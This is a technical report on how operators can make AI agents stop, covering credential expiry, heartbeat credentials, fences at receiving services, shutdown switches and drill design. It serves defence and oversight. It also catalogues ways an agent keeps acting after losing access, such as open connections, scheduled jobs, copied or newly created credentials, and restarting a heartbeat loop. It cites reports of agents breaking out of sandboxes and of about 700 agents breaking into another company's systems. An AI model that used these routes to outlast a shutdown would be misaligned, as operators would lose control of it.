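Microsoft offers this choice as a setting in its access reviews, in which people periodically decide who should keep access to a group or an application. If the reviewers don't respond, the system can leave access unchanged, approve it, remove it, or follow an automatic recommendation. One type of automatic recommendation favors approving anyone who signed in during the past 30 days. This rule would be a bad one for AI agents, because it would renew a runaway agent's access if the agent had been active recently.

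Removal also depends on whether an administrator has set the system to apply the results automatically. If not, someone has to apply them by hand, so access still remains in place when reviewers don't respond. Microsoft warns that with automatic removal on, everyone could lose access to the resource if the reviewers fail to respond.

For the most powerful accounts, the recommended setting can preserve access when nobody answers a review. Tenable's *5.3.3 (L1) Ensure 'Access reviews' for privileged roles are configured* tells administrators to choose "No change" for unanswered reviews. It warns that a wrong setting could automatically remove roles from emergency accounts, which a company keeps for times when nobody can sign in normally. The advice makes sense for an account that sits unused until a crisis, but under the same setting, an AI agent with similar powers would keep them through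 every ignored review.

A person can't reasonably approve every credential. A program that renews a one-hour token after 48 minutes would need 30 approvals a day, and whoever had to give them would soon approve without looking or write a script that always approves, which is the same as automatic renewal.

Two time limits are more practical. The program renews its short-lived credentials automatically, but only until an approval runs out, say at the end of the working day. Kerberos' renewable tickets have a second expiry time of this kind. *RFC 8739* also requires each order for website certificates to have an end date, and no certificate may expire after it. If the issuer doesn't make the last credential expire with the approval, the program can keep its access for up to one more credential lifetime.

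### Limiting the number of calls

A fast program can do a lot in a few minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures the damage by the number of calls an agent can still make after the issuer revokes its permission. With expiring credentials, that number is at most the agent's call rate multiplied by the credential's lifetime.

Parakhin compared four arrangements in a simulation of an agent that updates sales records. Time passes in ticks, which have no fixed length in seconds. The agent makes 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes the agent's permission at the start.

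| How the agent loses access | Calculation | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Its credential expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| It checks its permission every 23 ticks, with a one-tick delay | 100 × 24 | 2,400 |
| The issuer notifies it immediately, and the message takes 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Its credential allows 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

The simulated results match the calculations exactly because the agent's speed never varies. They confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real agents. Only the last number, the result with the use limit, doesn't depend on speed. An agent ten times as fast would make 60,000 calls before a 60-tick credential expired, but still only 50 with the use limit.

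This holds only if the issuer refuses renewal, so a use limit can replace a short lifetime but not the refusal. In Parakhin's proof, an agent that has made its 50 calls must ask for a new credential, and the issuer, having revoked the permission, denies the request. If nobody has revoked the permission, the agent gets another 50 uses, and at 100 calls per tick it renews twice per tick.

A smaller limit means more renewals. If each renewal takes one extra request, a limit of 50 adds 2% to the number of requests and a limit of 10 adds 10%. In the simulation, the agent counts its own uses of the credential, which wouldn't restrain a program that ignores the limit. If the verifiers count instead, they have to share the total, or the agent could use the same credential up to the limit at each one. Sharing the total requires the network requests that offline checks are meant to avoid.

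A use limit is less effective against slow programs. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten agents at a bank each had about an even chance of acting in any tick. With a limit of 60 uses, they made 32 unauthorized calls on average after revocation, compared with 30 under a 120-tick lifetime. The comparison favors expiry, though, because the revocation came only 20 ticks before the credentials expired. An agent that makes one call an hour would take two days to use up a 50-use credential. A credential with both a use limit and a time limit covers fast and slow programs.

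Neither limit controls which calls the agent makes. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could choose the 50 most damaging ones, and deleting a database may take only one.

### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a system in which access lapses within seconds unless a running program keeps affirming it. It is meant for groups of AI agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, creates and directs others, called workers. If an operator shuts down only the orchestrator, workers with ordinary tokens can carry on. The proposal works as follows:

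1. The orchestrator gives each worker a key and a credential tied to the orchestrator's own signing key.
2. Every ten seconds, the orchestrator signs a short message with the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to the workers. This message is the heartbeat.
3. When a worker calls a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The worker signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
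4. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

The service needs only its own clock and a saved copy of the orchestrator's public key, so it can refuse a worker even when the service is cut off from the rest of the network. The credential itself can be valid for 24 hours, because the age of the heartbeat determines when access ends.

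When the operator kills the orchestrator, no new heartbeats appear. The last one remains acceptable until three more periods have passed, so every worker loses access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. In a test with these settings, all workers lost access within 39.2 seconds. A service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted requests for 70 seconds.

Deochake also tested the system with five workers that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and made tool calls continuously. After the orchestrator stopped running, workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, which was within the 20-second bound given by the test's settings. Workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid when the measurement ended.

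The figure of 175 calls depends on how long Deochake measured. Both groups made about four calls a second, so workers with one-hour tokens could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. With the recommended 40-second bound, workers with heartbeat credentials could make up to 160.

Deochake's comparison also assumes that the workers with ordinary tokens don't renew them. If they could, they would keep their access past the hour, and heartbeats would have a larger advantage than Deochake calculates. But an operator who can refuse renewal could also use five-minute tokens, which would cut the wait to about five minutes. Heartbeats would then be roughly seven times as fast, instead of the 90 times calculated for one-hour tokens.

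In another test, a worker instructed to ignore all authentication errors and continue made ten attempts, and the verifier refused them all. When the only protection was a filter inside the agent's own software, a worker with the same instruction made 20 successful calls after revocation. These results support leaving enforcement to the verifier.

Deochake also gave a simulated thief a copy of a worker's key and its latest heartbeat. While the orchestrator was running, both the thief and the worker had access. Both lost it 13.2 seconds after the revocation, whereas a stolen one-hour token can work for up to 3,600 seconds. The verifier couldn't distinguish the copy from the original, so it could not have cut off only the thief.

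The system makes it easier to stop many workers but still depends on someone stopping the orchestrator. Deochake leaves detecting bad behavior to other tools. An orchestrator that misbehaves unnoticed keeps sending heartbeats, and its workers keep their access. If the orchestrator is an AI agent that can run commands, it might also start a second copy of the heartbeat loop elsewhere. It would therefore be safer for a separate program, controlled by the operator, to send the heartbeats.

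Cutting off one worker is less certain. Deochake suggests leaving that worker out when the orchestrator distributes heartbeats, much as Gray and Cheriton's server leaves a file out of its broadcast. But every worker receives the same heartbeat, so any other worker could pass it on to the excluded one. In one version of the design, workers already forward heartbeats to each other.

### The cost of failing closed

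A system fails closed if it denies access whenever it can't confirm that access should continue. Such a system also stops legitimate programs during an outage. For example, when a SPIRE server goes down, every program that depends on it stops. *Sovereign Execution Broker* reports that its service rejected all requests once it lost contact with the revocation service and its saved information expired.

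Deochake simulated 100 legitimate workers over 100 heartbeats to estimate how often lost messages would interrupt them. When 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, because a worker loses access only after missing four in a row. When 30% were lost, they refused 1.24%. Real networks often lose many messages at once, and if no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, all the workers stop. Deochake calls that unacceptable for critical work.

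Most remedies for wrongful refusals also slow a deliberate stop. If the orchestrator sends heartbeats for three future periods in advance, wrongful refusals at 10% loss fall from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the workers still have those three heartbeats after the operator kills the orchestrator, so the longest wait for a stop rises from 40 seconds to about 70. A grace period of three heartbeats has the same effect on the wait. Sending every heartbeat over two separate networks reduces wrongful refusals without lengthening the wait.

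Ordinary tokens have the same trade-off as SPIRE certificates with a long `availability_target`. If an outage begins just before the program is due to renew, the program has only (1 − f)L left on its current credential. To survive any outage of length D, the program therefore needs a credential with a lifetime of at least D/(1 − f). Apart from r and c, that lifetime is also the longest the operator may have to wait after a refusal.

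| Outage the program must survive | Lifetime needed if it renews at 80% | Lifetime needed if it renews halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 hours |

Renewing earlier makes a refusal take effect much sooner, provided that the operator also shortens the credential's lifetime. A program that renews halfway through the lifetime can survive a ten-minute outage with 20-minute credentials instead of 50-minute ones, but it has to renew 144 times a day instead of 36.

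Deochake argues that AI systems should fail closed where a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. That is reasonable for an agent that can move money or delete records, if the work can wait out an outage. It is harder to justify for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running, because suddenly losing access could itself cause irreversible harm. An operator can limit the disruption by giving the agent its own identity and applying short credential lifetimes only to that identity. The programs that monitor the agent can then have longer-lived credentials and keep working through an outage that cuts the agent off.

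## What continues after a credential has expired

A program can still have effects after its last credential expires. Other services may act on requests they accepted earlier, and the program itself is still running.

### Connections that stay open

Many services check a credential when a program connects and never check it again. Amazon's Aurora databases, for example, can accept a token in place of a password. According to AWS's *Connecting to your DB cluster using IAM authentication*, the token is valid for 15 minutes, and the database denies a connection request made with an expired one. But the token "doesn't affect the session after it is established", according to AWS. A program that connects at 09:00 could still be changing records at noon if the connection stayed open, even if the token were valid for only one minute.

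With a service like this, a thief who connects before a stolen token expires can also stay connected afterward.

Apache Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, originally had this weakness too. When its developers added support for OAuth tokens, they let programs fetch new tokens in the background. They specified that new tokens would not affect existing connections, and noted that Kerberos connections treat expired tickets the same way. *KIP-368 Allow SASL Connections to Periodically Re-Authenticate* later proposed a fix, which the developers adopted in version 2.2. An earlier version of the proposal explained that giving a client a short-lived token "has no benefit", because the server never challenges the client again once it has connected.

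A Kafka server can require each client to authenticate again within a set time. If a client misses the deadline, the server disconnects it the next time it tries to use the connection for anything other than authenticating. The setting is off by default, according to Conduktor's *connections.max.reauth.ms*. Even with it on, a program that can still renew its token can authenticate again and stay connected, so to cut it off the operator also has to refuse renewal.

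Connections that use certificates can also outlast a change of certificate. Citrix's *Graceful cleanup of SSL sessions* covers equipment that handles encrypted connections for other servers. If an operator replaces a certificate on this equipment, even because the old one may have leaked, existing connections keep the old settings until they close. To end them at once, the operator must disable and re-enable each affected component. Connections can also continue after a certificate expires, because the two sides normally check certificates only while setting up a connection.

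### Work that another service has accepted

A program can ask another service to do something later, and that service usually acts with its own credentials. For example, an AI agent with the right permission could create a Kubernetes CronJob, which starts a pod at set times. Kubernetes would keep starting those pods after the agent's token expired, and each pod would normally get a new token.

Even an ordinary request can outlast its permission, because the service checks permission before it acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, paused work between the check and the action, changed the state that was supposed to end that work, and then let it continue.

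- In Kubernetes, the API server had approved a request to save a configuration object when Santos-Grueiro deleted the program's permission. The API server refused a new request but still saved the object from the earlier one, in all 30 trials.
- NATS, a messaging system, had already delivered a message to a program when Santos-Grueiro emptied the queue. NATS then reported no stored or pending messages, but the program went on to publish a message of its own in all 30 trials.
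- Kafka can report that it has deleted a permission before all its servers have applied the change. In all ten trials, a server that lagged behind accepted a write it should have refused. Waiting for every server to catch up was not enough either, because a write that had already passed the check still went through.

These trials show that late effects are possible, but not how common they are, because the pauses were deliberate. They also tested withdrawn permissions or messages rather than expired credentials. Expiry leaves the same gap between the check and the effect, since a service normally checks the expiry time before it starts work. That gap may last milliseconds for a direct request or days for a queued message.

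After a failure, an operator may not know whether the work was done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase request that times out. Revoking the agent's permission prevents a second attempt, but it doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The operator has to check with the seller.

### Credentials obtained with the first one

A program can use one credential to get another that expires later or never. In ServiceNow, a platform for business software, a client can use an OAuth token to start a session and then identify itself with a cookie. ServiceNow's *Invalidate Session After OAuth Token Expiration* describes a setting that makes the cookie stop working when the token expires. The setting is on by default in new installations but off in upgraded ones, where the cookie keeps working after the token expires. A program that can create AWS users,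 as the programs in Uptycs' experiments could, can get a key that never expires.

Other services may also keep their own records of what a program is allowed to do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested eight gateways, which stand between AI agents and their tools and control which calls go through. They also ran two receivers, each meant to pass revocations on to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the researchers had blocked one of them from passing it on. Of the 225 calls in each round, 112 went to that receiver's four gateways, which let them all through, and all 112 took effect. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the proportion does not estimate how often revocation fails.

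Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with a live AI agent, which could react to each result. In 20 runs with the blocked receiver, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation, and those calls made 145 changes to files or databases. In 20 runs where the revocation reached every gateway, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all.

Expiry is a useful backup to revocation in this design. The permissions have an expiry time, so a gateway that enforces it will eventually refuse the agent even if the revocation never arrives.

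### Computation that needs no credential

A program can use the processor and change files on its own machine without a credential. If an AI agent's language model runs on the same machine, the agent can also keep planning. To stop this, someone has to end the program, and the cancel function in the agent's own software may not be enough.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks for building AI agents. The tests used no language model or API key. Each test ran a small workflow of ordinary functions, in which a tool produced an "effect" by adding an entry to a log in the program's memory.

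To test cancellation in the Python frameworks, Khan started a slow tool on a separate thread (a line of execution within the program) and cancelled the run while the tool was working. A framework failed if the log entry appeared after it had reported the cancellation. In the timeout tests, a deadline passed while the tool was working.

| Framework | Effect after a reported cancellation? | Effect after a reported timeout? |
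|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No; it refuses to set its timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Yes | No, but only because it reports the timeout after the tool has finished and the effect has happened |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes |

In all six frameworks, an effect occurred after a reported cancellation, and in three, an effect also occurred after a reported timeout. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding code.

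The result also depended on how the programmer wrote the tool. In three of the frameworks, Khan tried tools that Python can interrupt while they wait, and cancellation worked in all three. Similar tools in LangGraph.js still produced late effects. The tests don't measure how often this happens in practice, but Khan found public reports of the same problem, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it or it timed out.

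Khan ran the same kind of test on Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped before producing its effect, but a task that sent no reports produced the effect after Temporal had reported to the caller that the run was cancelled. Temporal's documentation says that cancellation depends on the task's cooperation, so this behavior is intended.

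Expiry could not have prevented any of the late log entries, because writing them required no credential. Ending the whole operating-system process would have prevented them, because its threads end with it. If the tool had been calling an outside service, that service could have refused any call that arrived after the token expired.

### A fence at the receiving service

Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent can still cause an effect after an operator has cancelled its task, revoked its token and confirmed that its process has ended. Before the shutdown, the agent had reserved something with a provider and put a message in a queue. A separate worker program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase or some other lasting change.

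Deleting the worker would prevent this, but the worker may also be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang instead have the receiving services reject the old work. Every authorization has a version number, which stays attached to any work the agent starts under it. If the current number is 7, a shutdown proceeds as follows:

1. The operator raises the number to 8 in a central record. From then on, nobody can issue new permissions under number 7.
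2. Each receiving service installs a fence, a check made at the last point where the service can still prevent an effect. The fence rejects any work authorized under number 7.
3. Each service reports which work it accepted before its fence was in place, and which messages it sent to other services.

The worker can continue a task if another person's permission independently covers exactly the same operation. Kleppmann recommends a similar remedy for expired locks, in which the storage service rejects a write with an older number than one it has already seen.

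Zhu and Wang tested the fence on one machine with a worker process that acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted its scheduled effect anyway.

| What happened after the worker scheduled the effect | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and a new number, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a new number and a fence | 0 of 2 |
| New number and fence, then a restart of the central record | 0 of 1 |
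| New number and fence, with a process that had loaded the old record | 0 of 1 |

Zhu and Wang did few runs, but they controlled the order of events, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the number alone did not block the effect, so the fence was responsible for the difference. However, the receiving service was a local stand-in, and the effects were harmless records. They analysed token revocation and process exit theoretically but did not test them separately.

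The method covers only services that the operator has registered and that can supply the required evidence. If a service can't install a fence or account for its outstanding work, the result is "Indeterminate", however long the operator waits. A service with a delayed task can look exactly like one without from outside, and checking other services can't reveal the difference. Even if every service reports an empty queue, a message may still be in transit between two of them, so Zhu and Wang require a matching receipt for every message sent. The fence can't undo effects that happened before it was installed.

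Santos-Grueiro built a fence for real Kafka servers that blocks new writes under a deleted permission and waits for earlier ones to finish before it reports success. With the fence, none of the ten trials produced a late write, and unrelated writes continued. The full version reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in tests. It covers one user's writes to one topic (a named stream of messages) on a fixed set of servers.

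A service can also recheck an agent's approval at the moment it makes a change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, withdrew coding agents' approval to publish to a live system while they were working. A publishing service that didn't recheck the approval accepted all twelve of the publications it should have refused, while one that did recheck accepted none. In eleven of twelve cases with the recheck, the agents kept working and published instead to a test system, which they had separate approval to use and which their instructions named as a fallback.

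### What a shorter lifetime changes

After a refusal to renew its credential, a program can still use the current one until it expires. In that time it can open connections, queue jobs and obtain other credentials. Shorter lifetimes reduce that time, but an agent can schedule a job in a second, and the job may then run for months.

| What remains | Does a shorter lifetime limit it? | What else can end it |
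|---|---|---|
| A connection checked only at the start | No | Closing it at the receiving service |
| A connection that requires a valid token at intervals | Yes, if the issuer refuses renewal | Closing it at the receiving service |
| A queued or scheduled job that the service doesn't recheck | No | Deleting the job, or a fence where the effect happens |
| A job whose original token the service checks again when it runs | Yes | Deleting the job |
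| A second credential with its own expiry | No | Revoking it, or removing its permissions |
| A second credential that expires with the first | Yes, if the issuer refuses renewal | Revoking it |
| A permission stored at a gateway | Yes, if the gateway enforces its expiry and nobody renews it | A revocation that reaches the gateway |
| Computation on the program's own machine | No | Ending the process |

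If a job could run only while its original token was valid, a job submitted in the evening with a five-minute token would fail overnight, even if everyone wanted it to run. The service can avoid this by checking whether the agent still has permission when the job runs, instead of whether the original token is still valid. The operator can then block the job by withdrawing the permission.

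## Checking whether an AI agent deployment will stop

An issuer renews a token for a capable AI agent the same way it does for a ten-line script. To find out whether an agent will lose access, an operator therefore needs to know where the agent runs and which credentials it can reach, not how it behaves.

### Where the agent runs

Most agents run where their operators put them, for example in a pod or on a virtual machine. The platform there automatically supplies an agent with new credentials, whether the agent is answering customers, sitting idle or deleting files it should not delete.

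An agent might instead copy its credentials to an outside machine and continue there. If it can't reach the metadata service, token file or socket from that machine, it can't get new credentials, and its access ends when the copies expire, as a thief's would. Short lifetimes do protect against the agent in this case. But if the original agent is still running, it can send each new token to the outside machine. The operator then has to stop the original before waiting for the copies to expire.

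An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have, such as a key in a forgotten configuration file. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). In those tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The operator can't use the formula for the longest wait with a credential found this way, because they don't know its lifetime or which issuer to contact.

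Sometimes the operator doesn't know that there is an agent to stop. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face halted the break-in before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents were responsible.

| The agent's situation | Does expiry end its access? | What the operator has to do |
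|---|---|---|
| In its approved environment, with automatic renewal | No | Refuse renewal or stop the agent directly |
| In its approved environment, after every issuer has refused renewal | Yes, within the longest lifetime | Keep refusing |
| On an outside machine, with copies only | Yes, when the copies expire | Wait, or revoke them where possible |
| On an outside machine, with new tokens arriving from an agent still inside | No | Stop the agent inside, then wait |
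| Anywhere, with other credentials it has found | Depends on those credentials | Find them and revoke them |

### What guidance and products offer

Advocates of short-lived credentials often present them as a way to contain agents. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) describes one of the more complete designs. A broker service gives each new agent its own identity and a token that covers only its current task. The token lasts five minutes by default and works only with a private key that the agent holds. The agent can renew the token before it expires, but only a limited number of times and never with wider permissions.

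Artis estimates the benefit with an example in which 100 agents work at once, each finishing its task in two minutes with a 15-minute token, and this happens 1,000 times a day. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, so thieves could use unneeded tokens for a total of 100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes, or about 21,666 hours, a day. Tokens that expire with the task would remove nearly all of that time. The figure doesn't cover agents that are still working, since their tokens haven't outlived their tasks.

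The limit on renewals does apply to a working agent. If the agent renews after a fraction f of each token's lifetime L and may renew n times, its last token expires (1 + nf)L after it received the first. With five-minute tokens, renewal after four minutes and a limit of ten renewals, that is 45 minutes. The agent then loses access even if nobody is watching it, whereas ordinary automatic renewal would let it keep access.

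An operator who relies on a renewal limit should check whether the broker counts renewals separately for each agent. In Artis's design, an orchestrator requests a credential whenever it starts an agent, and the broker checks the request against the most access the application may ever have. If the broker counts renewals per agent, an orchestrator could keep the work going indefinitely by starting another agent on the same task every 45 minutes.

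Artis lets tokens expire automatically in normal operation and uses revocation for incidents. Its design includes revocation of a token, an agent, a task or a whole chain of delegated agents, which takes effect in under 30 seconds. The revocation has to reach the services that receive the tokens, so an operator should test it at each of them.

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, sells a product for AI agents with a feature it calls a kill switch. As of June 2026, an administrator had to operate it by hand, in three steps:

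1. Disable the agent's record.
2. Disable the application linked to it.
3. Disable the authorization server that issues its tokens.

After that, the agent can't get new tokens. Expiry can stop a running program only if the program keeps being refused new ones. An operator who has rehearsed the three steps could carry them out in minutes. Okta explains that existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them.

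The name could still mislead an operator, because the switch doesn't end the agent's process and can't stop AWS from supplying credentials to the machine the agent runs on. Disabling an authorization server presumably also cuts off any other program that gets tokens from it, so giving the agent its own server would be sensible. Suspicious behavior doesn't trigger the switch. Okta planned automatic triggers but had not released any, and it told administrators who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for acting on them.

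The OpenID Foundation paper edited by South casts doubt on whether expiry suits fast agents at all. The argument is strongest for agents like the one in the paper's advertising example. At 100 calls a second, even a five-minute token allows 30,000 calls after a refusal, far more than a limit on the number of calls would. For an agent that makes one call a minute, the same token allows only five calls, and expiry works well enough.

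South also recommends short-lived, automatically renewed SPIFFE identities for agents. This is consistent with the doubts about expiry, because these identities are meant to replace permanent keys that a thief could steal. To remove an agent for good, South recommends deleting its identity as well as revoking its credentials, since an agent that has only lost its credentials may still be registered and could get new ones later. The company's login system then has to notify every connected service so that each can remove the agent from its own lists.

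Some newer token formats let an agent create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the issuer. South points out that there is no clear way to pass a revocation down the resulting chain of tokens. Expiry works better here because a new token can only add restrictions to the old one and so should expire no later. An operator can refuse to renew the first token and wait for the whole chain to expire, without knowing which agents are in it.

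### Stopping the model's output

OpenAI can stop agents in its own research more directly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Without that output, an agent cannot choose its next action, whatever credentials it has.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the system's name and says that it covers all research jobs that run models, including agents in training and in tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how a halt works:

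1. Monitoring models examine the agent's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as ended, the software refuses the request.

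The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from saved permissions, which the software can reuse for a short time without checking again. A saved permission works much like a very short-lived credential that Control Room refuses to renew. Unlike an ordinary token, it controls access to model output, which the agent needs to decide anything. An agent that loses only its cloud token can still plan and look for another way in.

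Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests from every job it covers until it is working again. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while the models OpenAI offers to customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

A halt of this kind can leave some of the agent's work running. Suppose the agent wrote a script that deletes one customer record every second and started it on a virtual machine. The script doesn't need a language model, so it keeps deleting records after the 35 seconds, using the machine's own credentials. An operator also has to end the agent's processes.

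Companies that rent a model from a provider can build something similar by sending all of the agent's requests to the model through a gateway they control, where they can refuse them. This works only if the agent can't reach the provider directly or switch to another model, so the operator should keep the provider's key at the gateway, out of the agent's reach, and block other network routes.

### Six steps

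The law gives little guidance on how to make a system stoppable. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or similar procedure. But Perez examined forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

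Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational and economic harms mostly lacked the legal authority. The exact percentage deserves little weight because language models did the classifying and the sample includes only incidents that somebody chose to report. Still, the results suggest that operators should build the means to stop an agent before they need it.

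An operator can check a deployment in six steps:

1. **List every credential the agent can reach.** The operator should search from inside the agent's environment, with the agent's own user account, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended to provide. The list should include the key for the language model, credentials that other programs have left readable, and any credentials the agent has permission to create.
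2. **Find who renews each credential and who can refuse.** The operator also needs to know which other programs a refusal would affect, and how to reach the person who can make it.
3. **Find the longest remaining lifetime.** The relevant expiry is the one the verifier enforces, plus any tolerance for clock differences. A Kubernetes token with the one-year extension counts as a year wherever a service accepts it. A permanent key has no bound, so somebody must be able to revoke it.
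4. **List the work that can outlive the agent's access.** This includes open connections, scheduled jobs, queued messages and other agents it has started.
5. **Choose a direct stop.** It should work without the agent's cooperation. Ending the process, blocking its network connections and refusing its model requests are all possibilities. Ending the process destroys whatever was in its memory, so an operator who wants to investigate may prefer to block the network first.
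6. **Run a drill that lasts longer than the longest lifetime.** Afterwards, the operator looks for calls that any service accepted when it should have refused them.

Step 2 becomes harder when an agent works with other companies' systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organization governs all the agents, it can act on any of them without another organization's help. If several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, each depends partly on the others. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents.

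Suppose a company's purchasing agent has a token issued by a supplier. The company can end the agent's process, but if someone has copied the agent's refresh token, only the supplier can refuse to issue them new tokens. The company should agree with the supplier in advance on a procedure for this, including who will take calls at night.

### One agent with three credentials

In this example, an agent runs in a Kubernetes pod on an Amazon virtual machine and makes two calls a second. It has three credentials. Its cluster token lasts one hour, because the operator has turned off the one-year extension. Its SPIFFE certificate also lasts one hour, and its cloud credentials last six hours. At 10:00, the operator decides that the agent must stop.

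| Credential | Issued | Expires | How the operator refuses renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster token | 09:40 | 10:40 | Deletes the service account |
| Cloud credentials | 09:50 | 15:50 | Removes the role from the machine |
| Certificate | 09:35 | 10:35 | Deletes the SPIRE registration entry |

If the operator only waits, there is no bound. The agent replaces each credential in time and can make 172,800 calls a day.

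If the operator refuses all three renewals at 10:00, the certificate stops working at 10:35 and the cluster token by 10:40. The agent can still use the cloud credentials until 15:50, long enough for 42,000 calls. If it had received them just before the refusal, it would have had the full six hours, enough for 43,200 calls. On average, the cloud credentials keep working for about three hours after a refusal, enough for roughly 21,900 calls.

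The credential with the longest lifetime determines the six-hour bound, so shortening the certificate's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would not change it. An operator could shorten many other certificates and tokens across a company without changing it either.

Denying all actions to the cloud role takes effect within minutes, even for credentials AWS has already issued. If it takes three minutes, the agent can make 360 more calls to cloud services. But the denial doesn't affect the other two credentials, which the agent keeps renewing. If the operator also refuses those renewals, the agent can keep making calls for at most one hour, up to 7,200 in total.

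The operator can end the process by scaling the agent to zero replicas, so that Kubernetes doesn't replace it. With a 30-second grace period, the agent makes at most 60 more calls.

| Action at 10:00 | Longest time the agent can make calls | Most calls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No bound | No bound | Everything |
| Refuse all renewal | 6 hours | 43,200 | The process, and work already handed to other services |
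| Deny the cloud role only | No bound | No bound | Access to the cluster and to services that accept the certificate |
| Deny the cloud role and refuse the other renewals | 1 hour | 7,200 | The process, and work already handed to other services |
| End the process and prevent a restart | 30 seconds | 60 | Copied credentials, and work already handed to other services |

The table assumes that the agent has no other credentials, that it can send all its calls to whichever service still accepts them, and that clocks agree. Two minutes of clock tolerance would add as many as 240 calls to each bound that depends on expiry.

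Ending the process is by far the fastest of these, so it should usually come first, but it doesn't disable copies of the credentials. If the agent sent its cloud credentials to another machine at 09:55, someone there could use them until 15:50. The operator should therefore also deny the role and refuse the other renewals. Denying the role is easier if no other machine uses it.

### Why a ten-minute drill can mislead

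Suppose the operator tests each measure on a copy of this deployment, with the same timings, and watches until 10:10.

| Action at 10:00 | What the operator sees by 10:10 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Services accept about 1,200 calls | The agent continues without limit |
| Refuse all renewal | Services accept about 1,200 calls | Access ends in stages, the last at 15:50 |
| Revoke the cloud role's current sessions | AWS refuses the agent's calls | The agent gets new credentials by about 15:45 and its access returns |
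| Deny the cloud role | AWS refuses the agent's calls | AWS continues to refuse them |
| End the process | No calls | A job the agent scheduled for 02:00 runs with its own credentials |

At the end of a ten-minute drill, refusing to renew credentials looks the same as doing nothing. A one-hour cluster token always has at least 12 minutes left when the kubelet replaces it, and the certificate has at least 30 minutes left when it is replaced, so neither can expire during the drill. An operator might conclude that the refusal had failed and undo it. The operator would also not notice a mistaken refusal, such as deleting the wrong registration entry.

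Revoking the role's sessions is more dangerous because the agent's cloud access returns after the operator has recorded a success and left.

For this deployment, a drill should last about seven hours, to cover the six-hour credentials with some margin. It should also run past the next scheduled job, which may mean leaving it overnight. The operator should start the drill just after the cloud credentials are replaced, to see the longest wait. If the credentials had only eight minutes left when the drill started, the operator could wrongly conclude that refusal always works that quickly.

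The agent has to make calls throughout the test, because an idle agent would also produce no accepted calls. A simple program can stand in for the agent and read one harmless file every few seconds with each credential. The operator should also save copies of the credentials on a separate machine and keep trying them, because a measure that stops the agent may leave a copied credential working. A second run with the real agent is worthwhile because an agent that can run commands may restart its own process or look for another credential when a service refuses it.

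Evidence that an agent has stopped should come from the logs of the services that receive its calls. The agent's own log may record a task as cancelled even though its effect still happened, or may stop when the agent's process ends. The operator should search the services' logs for every identity the agent could use, including those of other roles it could assume and jobs it could create, and treat any call accepted after the expected end as a failure that needs explaining.

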